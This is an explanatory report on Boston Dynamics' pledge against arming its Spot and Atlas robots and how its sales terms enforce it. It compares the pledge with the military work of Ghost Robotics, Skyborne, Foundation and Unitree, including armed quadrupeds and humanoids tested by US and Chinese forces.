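# Boston Dynamics' pledge against arming robots, compared with rival robot makers' military work

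## What did Boston Dynamics promise, and how does it enforce the promise?

Boston Dynamics is a robot maker in Waltham, Massachusetts, best known for its robot dog, Spot. On 6 October 2022, the company and five other robotics organisations published an open letter, "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized" (the 2022 letter), promising not to put weapons on their robots or help others to do so. No law required the promise, so it is a case of self-restraint, meaning a limit that a company sets on its own sales or products.

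Spot is a quadruped, a four-legged robot that can climb stairs and cross rubble that would stop wheels or tracks. It weighs about 70 pounds, and its owner can mount equipment on it, known as a payload, such as a camera, an arm or, in principle, a gun. Boston Dynamics also makes Atlas, a humanoid, which is a two-legged robot with arms and roughly human proportions. The company put Atlas into production in 2026 and committed that year's units to its owner, Hyundai, and to Google DeepMind. Both are general-purpose robots, which the company sells for many uses and did not design for one task or customer.

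Boston Dynamics banned weapons on Spot more than two years before the 2022 letter. When the robot went on sale in June 2020, buyers had to agree not to arm it. Associated Press' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000* (2020) traced the technology to decades of military-funded work. The US Marines had tried an early version as a load carrier and scout. According to TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026), it could carry only about 40 pounds and needed constant monitoring, and the military shelved the project.

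An army can use unarmed robots to inspect suspected bombs or carry supplies. A person aims and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance, while a lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Although Spot can follow an inspection route and find its way around obstacles without an operator, a gun on its back could still need a person to fire it. The companies that signed the 2022 letter objected to weapons on their robots, whether a person or software operates the machine.

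### The text of the 2022 letter

The immediate cause of the pledge was a series of homemade armed robots. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) described viral videos in which people strapped high-powered guns to legged robots and explained how they had done it. Some of the robots came from companies that signed the letter. One Russian clip from that summer showed a robot dog firing a submachine gun. The signatories worried about both injuries and their market. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, argued in a statement to Axios (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*) that society would not accept the technology unless the public could trust it.

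The other five signatories were Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid; ANYbotics and Unitree Robotics, which make quadrupeds; Clearpath Robotics, known for wheeled research robots; and Open Robotics, which maintains open-source robot software. The signatories' central promise, as worded in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, is not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics. They define none of these terms. A company could design a new robot solely for an army and argue that the promise doesn't cover it because it isn't general-purpose. The signatories also don't say what counts as a weapon. A rifle does, but tear gas, a stun device or a sensor that guides someone else's fire is harder to classify. The software promise is awkward for Open Robotics, since anyone can download open-source code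 and build on it without asking.

The signatories also promise not to support others in adding weapons. Supplying a gun mount would plainly break this promise, but selling an ordinary robot to an army that later adds its own gun might not. The signatories do not say whether repairs, spare parts or software updates for such a robot count as support. This ambiguity matters for Unitree, whose robots later appeared armed in Chinese military exercises.

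The signatories also promise to review customers' intended applications carefully, "when possible". They set no criteria for the review and do not commit to refusing a sale because of what they find. The review also relies on what the buyer discloses beforehand. It can catch a police supplier that openly asks for a weapon payload, but it is much less likely to catch a buyer who lies or who changes plans a year later.

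The signatories also pledge to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk. This is the weakest wording in the letter, because a company can explore features for years without building any. The signatories set no deadline and do not promise to report what they find.

In the clause most open to dispute, the signatories say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This could mean only that they decline to criticise the missiles, armed drones and other equipment that armies and police already had in 2022, or it could exempt governments from the pledge altogether. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the promise not to weaponize robots has no exception for state customers, and declining to object to other people's weapons is not the same as reserving a right to build them. But the clause gives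 no date for "existing", so as armies adopt armed quadrupeds, a signatory could claim that these too have become existing technology.

The letter's signatories created no body to monitor compliance, no penalty for violations and no way to expel a member. They acknowledged that their commitment alone was not enough, and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse and the rest of the industry to make similar pledges.

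### Enforcement through the Spot terms of sale

The letter binds only its signatories. Boston Dynamics binds its customers through the sales contract, which goes further than the letter required. Version 1.24 of Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, attaches several consequences to arming the robot.

Clause 5.2.2 lists prohibited uses, including intentional use of Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, use "as a weapon", and use "to enable any weapon". Any of these voids the warranty. This is a mild sanction, since the standard warranty lasts twelve months and a buyer who plans to send a robot into combat probably isn't counting on it. Clause 8.2 obliges the customer not to use Spot in any prohibited way, and a customer who does so bears the risk. Under clause 8.4, the customer also accepts the company's ethical principles, which rule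 out using the robots as weapons or as "autonomous targeting systems", a phrase with no equivalent in the 2022 letter.

Under clause 10.1, neither side is liable for indirect or punitive damages, and clause 10.2 caps the total that Boston Dynamics can owe a customer. Clause 10.3 removes both limits if clause 8.2 is breached. The cap in 10.2 never protected the customer, so the change that matters is to 10.1. If a customer arms a Spot, Boston Dynamics can also sue for indirect losses, which might include the business it loses when footage of the armed robot spreads. Clause 9.2 also requires the customer to cover claims from third parties whom it injures through a prohibited use.

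The strongest remedy is in clause 11.1. The buyer owns the hardware from delivery but only licenses the software. If the buyer uses the robot as a weapon or to enable one, the licence ends "automatically and immediately", and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions, though it has no duty to. The robot is of little use without its software, so this sanction could stop an armed Spot from working. The licence is also non-transferable, so as the clause is worded, a person who buys a used Spot gets the machine without the right to run it.

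Enforcement depends on the company finding out about a breach. The terms give Boston Dynamics no right to inspect a robot at the customer's site. Clause 12 allows it to use data from the robot to handle support requests and improve its products, but doesn't mention checking for weapons. The company may have little reason to check on a customer that never asks for a repair. Boston Dynamics can also relax the terms, either by amending the contract in a written agreement with the customer or by waiving a breach in writing.

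Boston Dynamics does not define "weapon" anywhere in the document. Its *FAQ* goes slightly further than the contract and rules out a Spot "configured to hold a weapon", but that still depends on what counts as a weapon. The omission makes no difference for a rifle, but for equipment that police call non-lethal, it leaves the decision to whoever at the company reviews the sale.

### Unarmed military and police work

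The promise does not exclude military customers, and Boston Dynamics is open about this. Asked in the same FAQ whether armed forces use its robots, the company answers "Yes, but only in non-weaponized applications", such as remote inspection, rescue and logistics. In a post explaining the 2022 letter, it said it was committed to partnering with police, military and government agencies that protect the public. The Dutch Ministry of Defence has Spot robots, according to *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). Boston Dynamics also lists the 2026 SOF Week, a trade fair for special operations forces, under bomb disposal on its events page. The main difference between the company and Ghost Robotics, its chief American rival in military quadrupeds, is that Ghost Robotics accepts weapons on its machines.

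Kelly put the number of Spots in operation worldwide at roughly 2,000, most of them with industrial customers, and found more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams using them in the United States and Canada. Under clause 8.5 of Boston Dynamics' contract, US public safety and law enforcement users must write a use policy for Spot and publish it before the first delivery. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. The clause does not extend to foreign police forces, and it does not mention armies.

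An unarmed robot can still be part of an operation that uses force. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot to corner him, then followed with tear gas. The state trooper who operated the robot told Kelly that the suspect was "stunned". Boston Dynamics forbids using Spot to intimidate any person, and a strict reader of clause 5.2.2 might question whether cornering a suspect counts as intimidation. The company evidently restricts what the robot carries and does directly, but not what the officers working with it do.

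### The cancelled flash-bang sale

A sale that fell through in 2026 tested the pledge. Semafor reported in May that Boston Dynamics had agreed to sell Spot to a police equipment supplier. The plan involved fitting the robot with flash-bangs, grenades that stun people with a bright flash and a loud noise.

According to one former employee, the company's internal ethics committee initially approved the deal after considering how it could make dangerous situations safer for officers. Executives then announced the sale and the committee's decision to staff. Employees objected to the committee's reasoning. They feared that police would use the robots against protesters, and that Boston Dynamics would have no control over how the robots were used once they left the building. One former employee cited a police raid about a decade earlier, unconnected with the company, in which a flash-bang landed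 in a toddler's crib and critically injured the child. Several employees raised their concerns at a companywide meeting a few days after the announcement, and the company withdrew from the deal soon afterwards.

A company spokesperson confirmed that the sale did not go ahead and said this was because it risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". She added that the terms of the deal barred using the robot for protest control. It could have been used only against armed or barricaded suspects or in hostage situations, where it could release noise-flash devices, smoke or an aerosol mist.

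Both accounts can be true, since the protest may have persuaded executives that the pledge was at risk. But if the former employee is right about the committee, the formal review allowed the sale and the staff stopped it. Without a definition of "weapon", the committee could treat a stun grenade as safety equipment, and the company could decide days later that it came too close to a weapon. Boston Dynamics gave up revenue to keep its promise, which counts in the promise's favour, but the episode also suggests that the promise depends a good deal on who works there. Other suppliers are willing to make such sales. Kelly noted that the US immigration agency had recently paid about $78,000 for a robot from the Canadian firm Icor Technology that can deploy smoke bombs.

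### The immigration agency's order

The second test involved that agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 27 August 2026 it published a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots and accessories. According to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026), ICE would buy without competing bids, and the contract would be performed at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia. The Next Web estimated from the robot's list price that the money would buy a few dozen machines at most. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its Spots with add-ons, and at that price ICE could buy four to eight. By late September ICE had a contract and meant to use the robots in hazardous places such as tunnels at the southwestern border, according to Terpstra's *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots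 named 'Spot'* (2026).

Nothing in the plan involves weapons, so the sale does not breach the text of the 2022 letter. ICE described the purpose as inspection, situational awareness and hazard assessment, and a senior official at its parent department told NBC News that the robots would not make arrests. Critics objected on other grounds. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that the last thing ICE needed was "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors". A petition in Massachusetts, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, asked the state to take back a $25 million tax credit from the company. Its unnamed organisers say that four robots were sold but also describe the sale as only planned, so the figure is doubtful.

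The signatories named the invasion of civil rights as a danger in 2022 but made no promise about it. Boston Dynamics' separate ethical principles rule out partnering with anyone who breaks privacy or civil rights laws. Illegal use, like weapon use, also ends the software licence under clause 11.1. To enforce this against a federal agency, Boston Dynamics would have to conclude that the agency was breaking the law and then switch off the agency's robots. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that the company did not respond when asked what happens if a customer violates the terms or the principles. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly in 2025 that the public cannot rely on a company's goodwill in such cases and needs laws.

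Both tests became public during a change of leadership. Playter left at the end of February 2026, as Wessling reported in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down* (2026), and the finance chief, Amanda McMaster, became interim chief executive. The policy held under McMaster. In May the company cited the pledge as its reason for dropping the flash-bang sale, and in response to the ICE reports it told the Boston television station WHDH (2026) that it strictly prohibited "any attempted weaponization" of its robots. Rohit Prasad, a former senior Amazon executive, became the permanent chief executive on 7 October, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). Both statements predate his appointment, so they don't show what he will do. The ICE work is due to run until April 2027, and Prasad will now be responsible for any decision about how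 the agency uses the company's robots.

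## Which American companies supply legged robots for combat?

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that did not sign the 2022 letter, makes the main quadruped used in American trials of armed robot dogs. Ghost sells the robot unarmed, another firm adds the weapon, and the military decides how to use the armed robot. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, has a more ambitious plan to build a humanoid that can pick up and use ordinary infantry weapons. Ghost has shipped more than 1,000 robots and Foundation has rolled out about ten, so there is far more evidence about Ghost.

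### The Vision 60

Ghost's robot, the Vision 60, weighs 105 pounds, 50 percent more than Spot, and costs about $160,000, according to Steinberg's *Philly’s Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). Its flat back can carry attachments such as sensors or an arm that can turn a doorknob. People can steer it from a safe distance using its video feed.

The figure of 1,000 robots since 2015 comes from Ghost itself, and The Robot Report's *Look back on 10 years of legged robots with Ghost Robotics* (2026) repeated it in April. In May 2022 the company's count was just over 200, according to The Washington Times (2022), so it probably shipped most of its robots after the 2022 letter. In July 2024 the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 paid $240 million for 60 percent of the company, according to Robotics Press' *Ghost Robotics*. The purchase gave LIG Nex1, which makes missiles, control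 of Ghost, which still has its headquarters in Philadelphia.

Most of the robot's military work involves watching and measuring. Gavin Kenneally, Ghost's co-founder and chief executive, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that Vision 60s guarded the perimeters of eight US Air Force bases. In that testimony, he described cameras, chemical sensors and radiation detectors but did not mention guns. Ghost's sales page for armed forces, *Optimizing Military Operations*, offers the robot for reconnaissance, hazard detection and bomb disposal, and none of the payloads it features is a weapon.

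The market is also still unsettled, despite the 1,000 shipments. In December 2025 Kenneally acknowledged that the US military still had no formal requirement for quadrupeds, the statement of need that normally comes before a large purchase, according to Roaten's *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*. American units have bought and tested these robots, but the Pentagon has not yet made them standard equipment.

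### How the robot gets a gun

The Vision 60 can carry about 22 pounds, enough for a sensor or for a light gun with the motors and sights needed to aim it. The rifle maker SWORD showed this in 2021 by mounting its SPUR rifle on the robot.

Roaten (2023) reported in *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry* that the US Army had since attached an M4A1 carbine to a Vision 60 and was considering the newer XM7 rifle. Bhavanjot Singh, who managed the technical work, said the Army was interested in legged robots because they can cross ground that wheeled robots can't and because it hoped to make them cheap enough to lose in place of soldiers. The robot costs $160,000 without a weapon, so it is still some way from being expendable.

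In 2024 the Marine Corps' special operations command tested two Vision 60s with the Sentry, a remote weapon system made by Onyx. The Sentry's cameras and recognition software find people, vehicles and drones and lock on to them. The software then alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. heise online's *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system* describes the Onyx equipment in detail, which makes it a better guide than *ghost robotics*, an online company profile that says the Marines tested SWORD's rifle.

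According to heise online, the system can also attack without human approval in its "Assign and Forget" mode. The Marines did not claim to have used this mode and said they followed current policy on autonomous weapons. If the description is right, the same robot can be a remotely operated weapon or a lethal autonomous weapon, depending on a software setting and the orders its operators receive, neither of which Ghost controls.

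### Skyborne's CODiAQ

The most advanced of these projects is CODiAQ, short for Controller-Operated Direct Action Quadruped. Skyborne Technologies, an Australian-founded weapons company with a base in Virginia, builds it by fitting a Vision 60 with a 12-gauge shotgun called Chaos or a 40 mm grenade launcher called Havoc. US Special Operations Command confirmed in May 2024 that it was considering both weapons, as White reported in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*.

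Skyborne launched the finished system in October 2025. Its announcement describes a robot that one person runs with a handheld controller (Skyborne Technologies, 2025). The robot handles its own movement so that the operator can concentrate on the mission, and onboard software recognises targets by day or night and helps with aiming. The operator commands the shot, as the product's name suggests, but Skyborne does not say outright whether the software could fire without a command. The company promises "precision lethality" but gives no hit rates or error rates to support this. It says that operators need only a few days of training.

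The Army's test organisation has since checked CODiAQ at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, according to the trade magazine HeliOps. After those checks, the system received a limited safety release in May 2026, which allows troops to use it in operational tests and "combat evaluations". The release is better evidence than a company announcement, but it concerns whether the system is safe for its users to handle. It does not show that the robot helps in a fight or reliably tells a combatant from a bystander. "Combat evaluations" might also include use on real operations, but the announcement does not define the term.

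The $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots, 28 weapon payloads, training and two years of support. That comes to about $464,000 per robot. At the Vision 60's usual price, the robots would account for roughly a third of the total, so much of what buyers pay for an armed quadruped covers work that Ghost doesn't do. The customers are several units within Special Operations Command and one foreign ally, which HeliOps does not name.

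Michael Trexler, the government's programme manager, said operators would receive their robots and live-fire training in October 2026. By early December, neither Skyborne nor the Pentagon appeared to have said publicly whether this had happened. The military has bought CODiAQ, an armed robot, and cleared it for trials, but there is no public record of its use in combat.

### Ghost's case for leaving the decision to customers

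Boston Dynamics bans weapon payloads for all buyers. Ghost Robotics lets buyers choose the payload but sells only in the United States and allied countries. Jiren Parikh, who ran Ghost until his death in March 2022, told TechCrunch that the company was "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots". He added that it did not know what its military buyers did with them.

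Kenneally kept this policy when he took over. He told The Washington Times in May 2022 that Ghost sold only to the US and allied countries, and called the robot "a tool". He also said there were no restrictions on shipping it anywhere. If so, Ghost's limit on buyers at the time was also a form of self-restraint.

Ghost gives its reasons in an essay on its website, *Robots in the Real World*. The company argues that in a democracy such policy "should be determined by the elected government and not by individual companies". It points to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and to the State Department's control over which countries can buy advanced American technology. Ghost applauds the spirit of the 2022 letter but objects that it doesn't define "general purpose", and cites the armed Unitree robots in Chinese military videos. That objection supports writing a clearer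 promise at least as much as it supports making none.

The other argument is that robots could save soldiers' lives. Troops entering a building must often go through a doorway that an enemy is watching. "The first person through the door experiences the vast majority of the casualties," Kenneally told Roaten, and he would rather have a robot go first and be shot at. Few people would object to that, but the robot in his example doesn't need a gun to draw fire and send back video. Police already use Spot for similar work.

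To justify the gun, a company has to show that an armed robot protects soldiers better than one that can only observe. Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, argued in an interview quoted in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) that enemies would not reveal themselves to a "docile" robot, so the first one in had to be "deadly". This is plausible, and an army could test it by comparing armed and unarmed robots in exercises, but neither company has offered such results to support it.

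Ghost's appeal to elected governments also has weaknesses. Ghost already makes a political judgement when it decides which countries are acceptable buyers, so it can't claim that companies have no place making such judgements. And Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, not the allied armies that Ghost also supplies. Once an ally has the robots, the American government may have little say in how they are used, as with CODiAQ's unnamed foreign customer.

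Responsibility is also harder to trace when three parties are involved. If an armed Vision 60 killed a civilian, Ghost could say that it sold an unarmed robot, Skyborne that it met the military's specification, and the military that the targeting software had misidentified someone. Ordinary weapons have several suppliers too, and armies usually hold the commander responsible. That works as long as a person decides on each shot, but it becomes much harder if the software decides.

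The main dispute about an allied buyer concerns Israel's use of Ghost's robots in Gaza. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in 2024 that Israel's army was using Vision 60s there to scout ahead of soldiers. Activists accuse Ghost of complicity in the killing of Palestinians. LittleSis, a database of corporate connections, lists a relationship between Ghost and the Israeli arms maker Rafael but does not specify what it is. Neither the scouting nor the listing is evidence that Israel put guns on the robots or that one of them killed anyone. But scouting can help soldiers find people to attack, so a critic of the war could reasonably object to unarmed robots too. Ghost's policy provides little basis for that objection, since Israel is an American ally.

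### Foundation's humanoid soldier

Foundation is more direct about weapons than Ghost. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran, told TIME in *MARCH OF THE MACHINES* that there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". He wants the company's humanoid, Phantom, to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". The human shape appeals to militaries mainly because a robot with working hands could use the rifles, doors and vehicles they already have.

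The first model, the Phantom MK-1, stands 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 176 pounds and costs about $150,000. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) describes it as designed only for war. But TIME found it being tested in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore, which makes it a general-purpose robot, so Foundation is doing what the signatories of the 2022 letter promised not to do. Pathak rejects such promises. He argues that Western companies should not leave the field to China, according to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which summarises a BBC report.

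Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, none of which is an order for robot soldiers. The contracts fund feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, according to Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* adds that the work includes breaching enemy positions, and that some of the contracts came with Foundation's purchase of a company called Boardwalk.

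In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for testing, in what it called the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. The US government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part. The robots mainly did logistics work in dangerous areas, such as collecting supplies, and did not fight. The Next Web also mentions reconnaissance. Pathak said the tests had proved the robot's potential for supply runs, which often expose soldiers to attack. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026) was less positive, noting that the robot could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof and lacked the battery life for large-scale use.

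Foundation promises that Phantom 2 will fix these problems. Its forecasts for the new model's payload range from about 88 pounds, double the old figure, to 175 pounds.

When TIME visited Foundation's headquarters in February, the company's Phantom robot held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle. The display did not show it aiming, absorbing recoil or staying upright while firing, all of which are much harder than holding a gun. According to The Next Web, no humanoid robot had fired a weapon in a conflict as of spring 2026.

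**Human control.** Foundation says that a person will always make the final decision to fire. It also wants Phantom to rely less on remote operators over time, and The Next Web sees a tension between these two aims. In principle, a robot could meet both by climbing stairs unaided but waiting for permission to shoot. However, Militarnyi lists jamming among the risks of using humanoids near the front. If the radio link fails, the robot either can't shoot or has to fire without permission, which would make it a lethal autonomous weapon. The signal is likely to drop inside buildings, where Pathak has spoken of sending humanoids to "go directly to the target". An army that depended on such robots would have a strong reason to let them fire without a link.

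Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that lethal autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war and less clear who is accountable. She also objected to the human shape, arguing that as civilian humanoids become common, people may fail to recognise a dangerous one. That objection applies to Phantom even when a person controls it, because someone used to humanoids in shops and warehouses may not think to run from it.

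Foundation aimed to produce 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. According to Tangermann, Pathak said in September 2026 that the company had rolled out around ten so far, including some with the Air Force. It may have built others that it has not placed with customers, but even a generous estimate of those would leave it far short of 10,000. Pathak had already sounded more cautious in April, when he said in Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year".

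The company's forecasts warrant caution for other reasons too. Foundation told potential investors that General Motors had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million order, CNBC reported in 2024. General Motors denied it, and LeBlanc confirmed that the denial was correct and said the marketing material embarrassed him. Pathak's previous company, the financial technology firm Synapse, went bankrupt the same year, with tens of millions of dollars in customer deposits unaccounted for.

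Eric Trump, the president's son, is Foundation's chief strategy adviser and has promoted its contracts on television. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". His role is an obvious conflict of interest, whether or not he is paid, but it does not prove that he influenced an award. At least one contract, worth about $1.8 million from the Air Force, originally went to Boardwalk. The sums are small by Pentagon standards, so the dispute will matter more if Foundation wins a production order.

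### The Army's humanoid competition

The US Army has also considered companies other than Foundation. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 proposals and produced ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). The Army named five winners the next day, and Foundation was not among them.

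According to InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), only one of the five winners showed a complete robot. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition built a humanoid that has ballistic protection and impact-resistant joints and combines AI with human control. Two other winners, ACEs Group and Hydroplane, make power systems. RAS Labs makes touch sensors for robot fingertips, and Velocity Explorations writes software that turns a commander's intentions into instructions for a robot. No weapon appears in the descriptions of the winning entries.

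The competition's funding was also modest, with $75,000 offered for a complete humanoid, $30,000 for a component, and up to $1.25 million for later contracts, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, presented humanoids as part of a wider push for autonomous machines. The military group behind the competition plans to work next on power and energy, the weakness that limited Phantom in Ukraine.

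## Has Unitree kept the promise it signed?

Unitree Robotics, the Chinese company among the six that signed the 2022 letter, denies selling to China's armed forces, and no public evidence proves otherwise. But Chinese state media have repeatedly shown soldiers with armed Unitree robots, and two months after Unitree signed, a Chinese university recorded buying Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". There is a stronger case that Unitree failed to vet its customers than that it armed robots or knowingly helped others do so.

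Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016 to make robot dogs more cheaply than Boston Dynamics, and it now dominates the market. The company claims 60 percent of worldwide quadruped sales, according to The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*. *How China Trains Your Robot Dog* (Thorbecke, 2025) cites an estimate of about 70 percent from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Unitree's cheapest dog, the Go2, costs $1,600. A Reuters investigation, *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), reports that Unitree sold about 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025 and that its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 at a valuation of about $9 billion. Unitree sells far more robots than Ghost, many of them through distributors, which makes it much harder for the company to know where each one ends up.

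### The armed robots

Unitree's difficulties began before it signed the pledge, when a Russian state news agency filmed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at a Moscow arms fair in August 2022. Muir (2025), in *China’s Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs*, calls it the M-81. It wore a black suit but looked strikingly like Unitree's Go1, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. Unitree co-founder Chen Li told the newspaper that the company did not support any military use. Unitree also said it could not trace the robot's source, and blamed resellers. So when it promised in October to review its customers' plans, it already knew it could lose track of robots sold through other firms.

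In May 2024 the Chinese broadcaster CCTV showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during Golden Dragon, an annual exercise with Cambodia. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, a republished Guardian article, reports that Unitree's name was visible on the robot's side and that a soldier controlled it with a handset. The article identifies the robot as a Go2, but the armed one was probably the larger B1. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* reports that CCTV described two robots, a scout of about 15 kilograms and one of about 50 kilograms that could also attack. Those weights match the Go2 and the B1, and Martina also identifies the robot that fired the rifle as a modified B1.

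In April 2025 China's People's Liberation Army released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". According to Kharon, a firm that investigates companies' links to security risks, a robot with a rifle hits a target in the video, and a close-up shows the logo of Unitree's smaller model, the Go2. In July a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree dogs. One carried a rifle, and the other fired a rocket across an athletics field. State media credited the demonstration to students, staff and a military training team.

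The evidence since then is less clear. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026), a study of PLA units near the Indian border, lists drills with armed robot dogs in December 2025 and February 2026 but does not name their maker. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W had appeared in joint drills in or near Mongolia, weeks before the robot's unveiling. If true, this would be the hardest case for Unitree to explain, because a reseller can't easily divert a product that isn't on sale yet. But no other outlet appears to have confirmed the sighting, and the article may have confused two robots, because it calls the AS2-W a "robot wolf", the usual name for another company's military robot.

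### The army's robot wolves

That other robot, the wolf, is the armed quadruped now most prominent in Chinese exercises. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) says it was developed by China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms maker, and Chongqing Jianshe Industry. The PLA used both kinds of robot together in a March 2025 drill in southern Xinjiang. According to Younten, the wolves carried the weapons, while the Unitree dogs mostly hauled supplies and scouted. In October, wolves with rifles and rocket launchers took part in mock beach landings.

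The PLA doesn't need Unitree to have an armed quadruped, because it already has one that an arms maker built for combat. Without Unitree, it would lose a cheap scout and porter. The division of labour in Xinjiang also counts slightly in Unitree's favour, since carrying supplies is not weaponization.

The congressional committee alleges a closer connection. It says Unitree and Jianshe signed a formal partnership in 2025, and notes that the wolf's resemblance to Unitree's B2 has led to speculation about shared technology. Its sources for the partnership are Chinese online posts, one of which describes the cooperation as speculation in its headline. This evidence is not enough to show that Unitree helped build the wolf.

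### American research, purchases and restrictions

Unitree's designs owe much to the American military. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to improve robots. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearboxes from their robots and put motors in the legs, which helped the machines sense and respond to the ground. One of those researchers, Gavin Kenneally, is now the chief executive of Ghost. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built on the work in its Mini Cheetah, which it presented in 2019.

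Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah, told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical "to the millimeter". Wang had cited MIT's earlier robots and Kenneally's paper in his 2016 master's thesis. The researchers had published their findings openly, so Unitree did nothing underhanded by using them. Unitree says it developed its motors independently, and Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, credited it with the engineering needed for mass production. The origin of the designs has no direct bearing on the promise, but Wang's thesis also listed defence among the possible uses of his work, so he had considered military customers six years before his company signed the letter.

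The US Army has also tried to buy Unitree's robots. Federal agencies must normally favour American goods, but the Army obtained waivers because it could not find enough suitable American robots. A September 2023 waiver covered two robots, which Martina describes as Go2s, although the House Select Committee on the CCP cites the waiver with a title that refers to the Go1. Two Department of the Army waivers, *One (1) Unitree Robotics Go2 EDU* (2024) and *Unitree Go2 EDU with accessories* (2024), cover one robot each. The Wire China found that the Army had set aside more than $60,000 for four robots, which matches the total in these waivers. The Army wanted at least some of them for research. The Marines went further in autumn 2023 by attaching a rocket launcher to a Go1 so they could fire it remotely.

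In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, after publishing and withdrawing a nearly identical list in February (DLA Piper, 2026). The Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies after 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The indirect ban may matter more for Unitree, because the Army has dealt with its American distributors.

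The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Unitree because of its indirect ownership by, and affiliation with, the commission that manages China's state assets, and because of government help through the "Little Giant" programme for favoured firms. The entry does not mention armed robots or sales to the PLA, so it is not an official finding that Unitree arms the PLA.

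In July the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market unless the Pentagon approves them. Retailers can keep selling models that are already authorised, and this rule doesn't stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots. In its formal notice, the FCC defines the banned robots by where they are made, so the ban covers far more than Unitree, and it lists its concerns as hacking, surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers. Neither measure penalises Unitree for breaking the 2022 letter.

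### Testing Unitree's defence

Unitree has said much the same thing since 2022. It told The Wire China that its products are for civilians and that it has no business with military-affiliated parties. In August 2025, after the Chongqing footage, it said third parties had made all the military modifications, according to *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026).

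No public evidence shows that Unitree's own staff fitted a weapon to a robot, or designed a weapon mount or firing control. Showing that the company broke its promise not to arm robots would require such evidence. The Guardian's reporter thought the robot in the Cambodia footage looked like a consumer product with a rifle bolted on top. The Marines' test suggests that a military can arm robots on its own.

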